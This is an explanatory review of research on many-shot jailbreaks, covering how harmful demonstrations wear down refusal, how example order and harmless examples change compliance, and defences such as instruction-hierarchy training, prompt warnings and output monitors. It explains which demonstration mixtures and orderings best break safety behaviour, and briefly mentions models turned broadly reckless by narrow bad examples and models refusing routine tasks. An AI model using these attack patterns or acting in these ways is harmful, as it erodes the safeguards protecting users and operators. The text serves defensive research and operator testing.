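A model shown examples of harmful compliance might infer that the assistant helps with everything, or more specifically that it helps with harmful requests. To separate these possibilities, Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed harmless examples, in which the assistant answers an ordinary request, with harmful ones, in which it answers a harmful request. They compared three hypotheses for prompts containing $N_b$ harmless and $N_h$ harmful examples.

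| Hypothesis | What determines compliance | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | $N_b + N_h$ | With the total fixed, the mixture makes no difference |
| Harmful count | $N_h$ alone | Adding harmless examples makes no difference |
| Joint count | $N_b$ and $N_h$ separately | Adding harmless examples raises or lowers compliance |

They tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1,404 harmful queries from three benchmarks. They ran each query twice with different randomly drawn examples, for 2,808 responses per condition. A classifier identified refusals, and every other response counted as compliance, even if it was vague or useless. The rates therefore measure the loss of refusal better than they measure harm.

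The first test used six fixed totals, from 4 to 128 examples, and varied the harmful share from none to all. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. In GPT-OSS-20B, compliance stayed low and barely changed, but there were so many responses that even these small differences were significant at four of the six totals. The total-count hypothesis therefore fails for all four models.

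### What harmless examples do

The second test held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. Dai and Patel then fitted a logistic regression, in which $P$ is the probability of complying:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

If the harmful-count hypothesis is right, $\beta_2$ should be zero. Assuming natural logarithms, going from no harmless examples to 31 multiplies the odds that the model complies by $32^{\beta_2}$.

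| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds multiplied by | A 50% compliance rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.2010 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1782 | 0.54 | 35% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.0118 | 0.96 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.0319 | 1.12 | 53% |

In Gemma and Llama, harmless examples made refusal more likely, even though most of them had nothing to do with safety. Dai and Patel call this effect dilution, but they didn't measure attention, and the term here means only that harmless examples lower compliance. OLMo's coefficient can't be distinguished from zero, so the harmful-count hypothesis isn't ruled out for that model.

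The positive coefficient for GPT-OSS is less certain than its p-value of 0.011 suggests, because the significance test treats about 42,000 responses as independent even though they come from the same 1,404 queries. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained the model to resist long runs of harmful examples but not mixtures, though they had no way to check this.

For Gemma and Llama, they suggest that harmless examples strengthen the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. This is untested, as is Sun and colleagues' similar explanation for agents. A simpler possibility is that harmless examples take attention weight away from the harmful ones. Neutral text of the same length would be a useful control. Distance is an unlikely cause, because the harmless examples came first and the harmful ones were still right next to the query.

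### Before and after preference training

Dai and Patel could see when this behaviour changed because OLMo's training stages are published. After supervised fine-tuning, examples of ordinary helpfulness made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. With $\beta_2$ at +0.0919, 31 harmless examples would multiply the odds of complying by about 1.4.

The coefficient was −0.0114 after preference optimization and −0.0118 after reinforcement learning, the final stage. Neither differs significantly from zero, but reinforcement learning did lower the overall rate of compliance.

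Preference optimization was also the training stage that helped OLMo most in Camassa and Shiller's trials, but both results concern the same model's training, and another developer's preference data might have a different effect. Dai and Patel call preference optimization the "critical training stage" in their abstract, but in the main text they say more cautiously that it coincides with the change. The second wording fits the evidence better, since nobody retrained the model without that stage or with the stages in a different order.

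### The last examples count most

Dai and Patel also arranged equal numbers of harmless and harmful examples in five ways. Compliance was highest with the harmful examples at the end, lower with the two kinds mixed, and lowest with the harmful ones at the start or in the middle. Moving the harmful examples from the start to the end raised compliance by 35 points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo. Compliance again hardly changed in GPT-OSS.

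The start and the middle gave almost the same results, despite being at very different distances from the query. The text just before the query therefore seems to matter more than distance itself. This is a form of the recency bias found in ordinary labelling tasks.

The main tests always put the harmful examples last, so their compliance rates are probably close to the highest these mixtures would produce. A safety test that uses only one arrangement could overestimate or underestimate the same model's compliance under another arrangement by 35 points.

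### Copying a format without complying

A model can follow the examples in one respect and ignore them in another. To measure this, Dai and Patel began every example reply with the same short phrase, either a neutral one or one that signalled agreement. They then checked whether the model's response to a harmful query began the same way.

Llama used the neutral phrase in 86.9% of its refusals when the examples contained it. With the agreeable phrase, the figure was 51.5%, so about half of those refusals began by agreeing to help. Anyone who judged these responses by their first words would wrongly count them as successful attacks. OLMo also copied the format when refusing, but less often.

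Gemma used the agreeable phrase in 52.1% of its compliant responses but only 0.1% of its refusals. GPT-OSS usually gave a standard refusal and copied almost nothing. Dai and Patel conclude that Gemma's refusal overrides the whole output, including the format, whereas Llama determines format and compliance separately.

The conclusion about Llama is well supported, because one behaviour can clearly occur without the other. For Gemma, the causation could also run the other way, because the opening phrase comes first and a model that has written that it will help may be more likely to do so. But it is harder to explain in this way why Gemma's refusals almost never used the neutral phrase either. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by patching the internal states behind refusal while leaving the examples unchanged.

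### Evidence or length?

The Bayesian account treats each harmful example as evidence that the task is to comply. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies it to models that process images as well as text, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 and several sizes of Qwen3-VL. In every model, attacks succeeded more often as the number and share of harmful examples rose. The paper interprets harmless examples as counter-evidence.

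The effect of the harmful share alone doesn't establish that interpretation. In a prompt with a fixed number of examples, a larger harmful share also means more harmful examples, which could produce the whole trend. Dai and Patel's second test is better suited to the question because it adds harmless examples without removing harmful ones. The added examples had a counteracting effect in two of the four models.

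Their regression also implies that each further harmful example has less effect. The odds of complying grow as a power of $N_h + 1$, so going from 7 examples to 15 multiplies the odds by the same factor as going from 15 to 31. If every single example multiplied the odds by the same factor, they would grow exponentially. Bigelow and colleagues needed a similar slowdown to fit the effect of persona examples. The slowdown in the regression also fits the power law of Anil and colleagues, because the loss is roughly one divided by the odds once complying is much more likely than refusing.

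*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt length can matter more than the content of the examples. A purely Bayesian account doesn't easily explain this, because text that carries no evidence about the task shouldn't change which task the model infers. A general weakening of safety behaviour in long prompts would explain it more naturally. However, most of these tests also included an instruction hostile to safety, which is itself evidence about the task and may have gained influence as the prompt grew.

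Length can't be the full explanation either. Dai and Patel capped the length of every example and kept the number of examples constant, but still found large differences between harmless and harmful ones in Llama and Gemma. The two studies used very different prompts, so both effects may be real, with each largely hidden by the other study's set-up.

Examples may weaken trained refusal by changing how the model represents the request, since trained refusal has no tokens that could lose attention weight. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that as harmful examples accumulated, the internal representation of the final query moved further from the region associated with refusal. Adding one safety example at the end counteracted the attack.

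Dai and Patel cite earlier work in which removing a single direction from a model's internal states suppressed its refusals, so such states can affect whether a model refuses. This doesn't prove that the drift in the query's representation causes compliance in many-shot prompts. Adding a safety example changes both the prompt and the representation, and either change could produce the effect. A more direct test would be to copy the query's representation from a prompt without examples into one with them and check whether the model refuses again.

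### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

An attacker might not need examples of the harm they want. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies a related effect of training called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad responses also behaves badly on questions about other subjects.

*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025, revised in 2026) extends the finding from training to prompts. Narrow bad examples in a prompt can produce broad bad behaviour even though the model's weights don't change.

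One explanation is that the model infers a pattern from ambiguous examples. Suppose every example shows an assistant giving reckless advice about one subject. The examples fit both an assistant that is reckless only about that subject and one that is reckless about everything, just as the exclamation-mark reviews fit both a sentiment rule and a punctuation rule. If the model assigns a higher probability to the general character, it will give reckless advice about new subjects too.

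Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that when the effect comes from fine-tuning, the model's earlier state matters. Misalignment varied across test questions, and the model's internal states on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also found a moderate to high overlap between the changes in internal states on the training prompts and on the test prompts, so fine-tuning on one subject moved the model's states on other subjects in partly the same directions. These measurements can't show whether examples in a prompt do the same.

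Examples about a single subject don't always generalise to others. When Anil and colleagues used only examples about discrimination, Claude 2.0 still refused requests about deception. Examples from many other categories did generalise. These results don't directly conflict with findings of emergent misalignment, because the test measured compliance with harmful requests, while emergent misalignment concerns a model's broader behaviour.

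### How well current models resist

Plain harmful examples have become much less effective against at least one leading model. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), a paper on attacks, cites an early study in which ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, from 1% to 87%. In the paper's own tests, plain harmful examples never succeeded against GPT-5.4, but the same material in another form often did, so a zero success rate in one test doesn't show how safe a model is against examples in general.

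Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's capabilities and safety, contain only indirect evidence. The closest measure is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In a large automated audit, another model inserted harmful turns into a conversation as though the tested model had written them. A judge then scored how badly the tested model behaved.

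Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 and less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on inserted text, although it resisted misuse better overall. Newer models are usually more robust, but not on every measure.

The inserted turns resemble harmful demonstrations, but the audit didn't vary their number, so it can't show whether a power law still applies. Some of the tests inserted text into the model's private reasoning, which commercial users can't do. Anthropic notes that the absolute scores are hard to interpret and lists very long interactions among the audit's possible blind spots. Many-shot attacks rely on such long prompts. The model is no longer Anthropic's newest. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9.

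OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes Astra as significantly more robust in longer interactions. These results combine different kinds of attack, and OpenAI doesn't give a separate rate for attacks that use examples.

GPT-OSS-20B is the best-documented case of resistance to examples specifically, because Dai and Patel tested it with up to 128 examples in different mixtures and orders. Size alone doesn't determine how well a model resists, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than the leading models and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma was far more susceptible.

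### Do written safety instructions hold?

The available evidence mostly concerns written instructions that reinforce a trained refusal, not ones that forbid something the model would otherwise do.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with no system prompt and with the one used on Claude.ai, which contains safety instructions. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without the system prompt and 94% with it. By the measure used earlier for agents, the system prompt prevented 85% of the failures. The margins of error were 14 and 7 points, so the exact share is uncertain. Three other Claude models improved by 21 to 42 points in the same test. On child safety, Fable 5.1's rate of appropriate responses rose from 84% to 100%.

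Written instructions can therefore still add a lot to the effect of training in a very capable model, and Anthropic advises developers to use them. But the simulated users in these conversations pursued their aims over several turns, and the prompts did not contain a long run of harmful examples. The results therefore measure how much the system prompt adds but don't show whether examples can override it.

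Kim and colleagues come closer to testing that. With a safe instruction in the prompt, the models mostly resisted harmful examples, although resistance weakened in some models as the prompt approached its maximum length. With instructions hostile to safety, the same attacks succeeded much more consistently. The researchers had selected 50 queries that models refused under the safe instruction without examples. This selection partly explains the resistance in short prompts, so the continued resistance in longer prompts is more informative.

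Even so, we can't tell from this comparison how much the safe instruction contributed, because the alternatives were hostile instructions, which may themselves have increased harmful responses, and the models' trained refusals were present in every condition. Measuring the instruction's contribution would require testing the same harmful examples with a safe instruction and with no instruction. A rule with no counterpart in training, such as the ban on repeating a reviewer's name, would need a separate test.

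## What keeps an instruction in force when a prompt contains examples?

An operator who wants the rule "Never repeat a reviewer's name" to hold in a prompt full of examples can move or reword the rule, choose a model trained to rank instructions, filter what enters the prompt, or check the answers. Researchers have tested all of these defences, but mostly against a competing instruction or an attack on trained refusal, so applying the results to a rule that demonstrations break takes some guesswork.

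### Where the rule stands

Unlike a user's message, a system prompt comes first, has its own role in the chat format, and usually reads like a policy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separates these differences by sending the same wording in different positions and roles. It uses 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, such as two different places to save a file. The paper tests 14 open models, most with reasoning both on and off, for 26 settings in total.

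When conflicting instructions came in separate messages from the user, a tool or the agent's saved notes, models followed the later one significantly more than half the time in 25 of the 26 settings. All but the gpt-oss models also usually followed later instructions over the operator's, which was placed first in the system prompt.

| Model family | Later instruction wins (user, tool, notes) | Operator's instruction wins when first | Gain from sending it last |
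|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% | 20–48 points |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% | Not possible |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% | 12–20 points |

These percentages leave out replies that followed none of the instructions. With those replies included, the smaller gpt-oss model followed the operator's instruction only 35% of the time and the larger one only 51%. This is partly because these models often asked a question instead of acting, which may be the right response when the instruction is a safety rule.

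The instructions were also mostly single lines. When Laddha and colleagues embedded them in realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words, the operator's success rate in gpt-oss fell by 15 to 30 points. In Qwen models it rose in some settings and fell in others.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy less often when it was sent first in the system prompt than when the same text was sent first in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points across all 26 settings. The chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system prompt, so those descriptions may have caused the drop, rather than the system role itself. The drop didn't appear in formatting tasks, which had no such tools.

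Sending the policy last helped wherever the chat format allowed it, but Qwen 3 still followed it most of the time in only 3 of 10 settings. Other late text gets the same advantage, including a malicious instruction in a tool's output. Within a single message, the order effect reversed, and the first of two conflicting lines took precedence 72 to 95% of the time. Moving a rule to the end of the system prompt may therefore not help as sending it in a later message does.

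Laddha and colleagues tested instructions against other instructions. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing demonstrations by setting system prompts against an earlier turn of the conversation. The system prompt set formatting rules, and the user asked a second question after receiving a reply to the first. The table shows average scores for six models from 2024.

| Conversation | Score |
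|---|---|
| The earlier turn agrees with the system prompt | 79.6 |
| Part of the earlier turn contradicts it | 68.9 |
| More of the earlier turn contradicts it | 59.5 |
| The current request contradicts it too | 17.7 |
| The rules are in the current request, and the earlier turn contradicts them | 84.2 |

A single contradictory turn lowered the score by about 20 points. When the rules were in the latest message, the score was almost the same as the 85.9 the models got without any earlier turn. The drawback for operators is that a rule in a user message ranks below one in the system prompt. The result is also weak evidence about long runs of examples, since there was only one earlier turn.

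Wording the system prompt's rules more strictly also raised the average score from 41.0 to 55.4 when the conflict was in the first turn. Stating the order of priority in the prompt, with the system prompt first, did not noticeably help.

Position seems to matter less in at least one newer product. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a configuration file that told it to begin every function with a certain comment. None of the factors tested, which included the rule's position in the file, the file's length (25 to 500 lines), and a contradictory instruction in a second file, had a detectable effect on how often the agent followed the rule.

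The odds that the agent followed the rule fell by about 5.6% with each function it wrote. If that rate were constant, an agent that complied 95% of the time on its first function would comply 89% of the time on its fifteenth. The actual decline was uneven, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. When the agent omits the comment the rule requires, that function stays in its record, where it could act as an accidental demonstration. McMillan found the trend during the analysis and didn't test this explanation. If the explanation is right, correcting omissions as they occur would help more than moving the rule within the file.

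### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's version, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe it, system messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and tool messages. An operator's rules usually go in the developer message. Each source $i$ allows a set of responses $C_i$, and the set that remains acceptable after considering it is

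$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $B_0$ contains every possible response. If the operator forbids names and the user asks for French, the model should answer in French without names. If the user asks it to include the reviewer's name, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the request.

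For each training task, Guo and colleagues wrote a high-priority rule and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it. Another model then wrote lower-priority messages designed to make the model being trained break the rule, and revised them after each attempt. The model being trained earned a reward when its response passed the check.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Chat quality dropped slightly, as the share of comparisons that the model won against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. Leaving out the training tasks that penalised needless refusals made the model 1.6 points more robust but cut its helpfulness score on safety-related requests from 77% to 61%.

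In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on pairs of messages, each an instruction to process the other. For example, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message is an instruction to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The model has to treat the lower-ranking message (here, the user's) as text to process, not as an instruction to follow.

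Chen and colleagues measured conflict resistance, which is a model's performance with a conflict divided by its performance without one. After training, it rose by 34.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 in Gemma4-12B on tasks quite unlike the training pairs. Average performance on prompts without conflicts changed little, rising 1.7 points in Qwen and falling 1.1 in Gemma. They didn't test attacks designed against the trained models.

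Neither ranking includes the assistant's earlier replies, where fabricated demonstrations usually appear. Chen and colleagues trained only on conflicts between system and user messages. In the OpenAI work, the attacking model could have written a made-up dialogue inside a user message, but that differs from a false reply in the assistant's own role.

The omission matters because text in the assistant's role usually shows acceptable behaviour during training, as Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) point out in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. A model may therefore learn to trust it. *IHDec* (2026), which proposes a defence that works during generation, does rank earlier assistant turns below system and user messages. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) leaves conflicts across several turns to a separate study, because the effects of task difficulty, length and accumulated history would be hard to separate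 from those of the conflict itself.

A hierarchy also can't settle a conflict between a rule and an example that breaks it when the operator puts both in the system prompt, because they have the same rank. Guo and colleagues used a written policy under which the later of two equally ranked instructions wins. If an example counted as an instruction, one placed after the rule would win under that policy. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, however, OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the second of two conflicting lines in the same system-level message only 29% and 33% of the time. An operator can't count on either the rule or the example winning, and should fix the example.

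Reminders can partly make up for weaker training. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After hierarchy training, reminders and similar additions added little or no robustness and reduced capability more.

### Why fine-tuning can delay an attack without stopping it

Hierarchy training teaches a model which text to obey. Developers can also train it directly on many-shot attacks. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten harmful examples, followed by a harmless response, then tested on prompts with up to 30. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave the same result in separate experiments.

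If the floor of the power law is zero, the loss on a harmful response is $L = Cn^{-\alpha}$, which becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

$$\log L = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

Like ordinary safety training, this targeted training raised the whole line but hardly changed its slope, $\alpha$, so each doubling of the examples still reduced the loss by about the same proportion. In Bayesian terms, training seems to have lowered the prior probability of complying without weakening the evidence from the examples.

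The number of examples needed to reach a given loss is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The next table extends the earlier made-up example to show why the slope matters more than the starting level.

| Effect of training | $C$ | $\alpha$ | Examples needed for a loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Doubles $C$ | 8 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Halves $\alpha$ | 4 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

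Doubling the constant only quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs, while halving the slope multiplies it by 64.

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some containing many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate response. On three of their four test sets, the fine-tuned model's loss no longer fell as examples were added. When the prompt contained 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate responses from 3–4% to 97–100%.

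Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result mainly to variety in their training data, which included dialogues with both standard and unfamiliar role markers. The length of the training prompts could also explain it. They tested up to 48 examples after training on prompts about that long or longer, whereas Anil and colleagues tested three times as many examples as they had trained on. On the fourth test set, the loss still fell. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that attacks on it might begin to work at about 256 examples, four times as many as the model's prompt could hold. Many current models accept prompts of that length.

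The costs were small in most of their tests. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before, and it still learned a new labelling task from examples as well as the original did. That task is only one check on whether the training damages in-context learning, and it was a simple one about odd and even counts. In long, friendly conversations, two AI judges preferred the original model's replies 52 to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18 to 23%. (They had no clear preference in the remaining cases.)

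### Changing the prompt before it reaches the model

The best-known defence against many-shot attacks changes the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Anil and colleagues added a written warning before and after the incoming prompt, which cut the success rate of an attack that used 205 examples to seek help with deception from 61% to 2%. In Anthropic's announcement of the work, they describe their more successful methods as classifying and modifying the prompt before the model receives it.

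This experiment directly tests a warning against examples, but it covers only one kind of harmful request, and the warning protected trained refusal rather than an operator's rule. The warning may have helped partly because it came after all the examples. The researchers left its possible side effects to later work. A warning against manipulation might lead a model to treat legitimate prompts with hundreds of demonstrations as manipulation, so an operator would need to test those prompts too.

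Another approach is to remove role markers from user input, so that a user can't present text as the assistant's earlier replies. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, attackers without the real markers got almost no harmful answers from the untrained Llama model on three of the four test sets. The defence was much less effective against the insulting examples, where only 27 to 46% of responses were appropriate.

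They suspect that this worked partly because the small model didn't understand unfamiliar markers. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the markers shifted the curve for Claude 2.0 but left its slope nearly the same. Stronger models may recognise a dialogue whatever markers it uses. Removing markers from users' text has little downside, but it doesn't address the operator's own examples or those that a search program retrieves.

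For those, the operator can check each example before it enters the prompt. The review service could search old replies for customers' names and delete or replace them. This removes the conflict so the model doesn't have to resolve it, though a simple search will miss nicknames and misspellings. Shorter prompts would also limit attacks, but they would reduce the benefit of long documents and extra demonstrations.

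### Examples of refusal

Examples of refusal did little to counter the effect of harmful examples. When Anil and colleagues placed some before the same 205-example attack, its success rate fell from 61% to 54%.

One reason may be that the refusals came first, with all the harmful examples between them and the query. Dai and Patel found that the last examples have the most influence, and a single safety example at the end did counteract such attacks in the 2026 study described earlier. The small number of refusals may also matter, since a few refusals are weak evidence against 205 examples of compliance.

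Examples of refusals may also add little if a model has already been trained to respond harmlessly. After Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models to do so, adding examples of harmless responses to the prompt no longer made such responses more likely. The side effects are a greater concern for operators. In studies by Wang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, examples of refusals made some models less safe, and in the second study they also caused models to refuse routine tasks. An operator who wants to use such examples should test their effect on both harmful and ordinary requests.

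### Checking the answer

An output check can catch a broken rule whatever the cause. Guo and colleagues used a second copy of the model as a monitor to judge whether each answer respected the hierarchy. Paid testers made the original GPT-5-Mini break a rule in 36.2% of their assigned tasks. That rate fell to 11.7% after hierarchy training and to 7.1% when the trained model also had the monitor.

The monitor received the whole conversation, so misleading examples could influence it too. An operator could instead give it only the rule and the answer, if those are enough to judge the case. An ordinary program can check the rule about names by comparing the answer with the reviewer's name, and demonstrations cannot affect that comparison. A model-based monitor adds cost and delay, and it may block acceptable answers.

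### A test an operator can run

An operator can run a fairly small experiment to learn how a particular prompt will behave, which can't be determined from published rates. The operator needs a set of cases in which the rule matters, such as reviews signed with a name, and a reliable way to mark the answers. Every case is run with four versions of the prompt, keeping the model, its settings and the rule the same. Suppose the rule holds in 97% of cases without examples, 95% with filler text, 88% with the real examples, and 83 to 93% with those examples in other orders.

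| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Real examples against no examples | −9 points | The total effect of adding the examples |
| Filler against no examples | −2 points | The effect of extra text and greater distance |
| Real examples against filler | −7 points | The effect of what the examples show and how |
| Other orders against the current order | −5 to +5 points | How much the result depends on order |

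In this invented case, the examples themselves do most of the damage. The operator should look for examples that break the rule or suggest that it doesn't apply, and remove similar ones together, because any left in could have the same effect. If the filler did as much damage as the examples, shortening the prompt or adding a reminder later in it would be a better first step. That result would be consistent with attention dilution but wouldn't prove it.

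The filler should match the examples in token count, position and role in the prompt. Laddha and colleagues did this in one experiment, replacing conflicting instructions with harmless ones of equal length. For this test, ordinary prose is better than question-answer pairs, which would themselves be demonstrations. No text is perfectly neutral, since even random text changed how safely some of Sun and colleagues' agents behaved. Two different fillers make such an effect easier to notice.

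Deleting the rule and rerunning the prompt with and without examples shows how much the rule contributes beyond the model's training. Testing a fix on ordinary requests shows whether it has made the model refuse too much. If a search program chooses the examples, the test should use sets it has retrieved, because a hand-picked set may leave out the faulty records.

Because every version uses the same cases, the operator can count how many change. If 12 of 200 cases break the rule only with the examples and 3 break it only without them, the net loss is 9 cases, or 4.5 percentage points. If the examples made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. Cases that fail in both versions, or in neither, don't affect this calculation. If the model's answers vary between runs, the operator needs to run each case several times in each version and compare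 the failure rates per case. Even with a true failure rate of about 1.5%, a test of 200 representative cases could show no failures.
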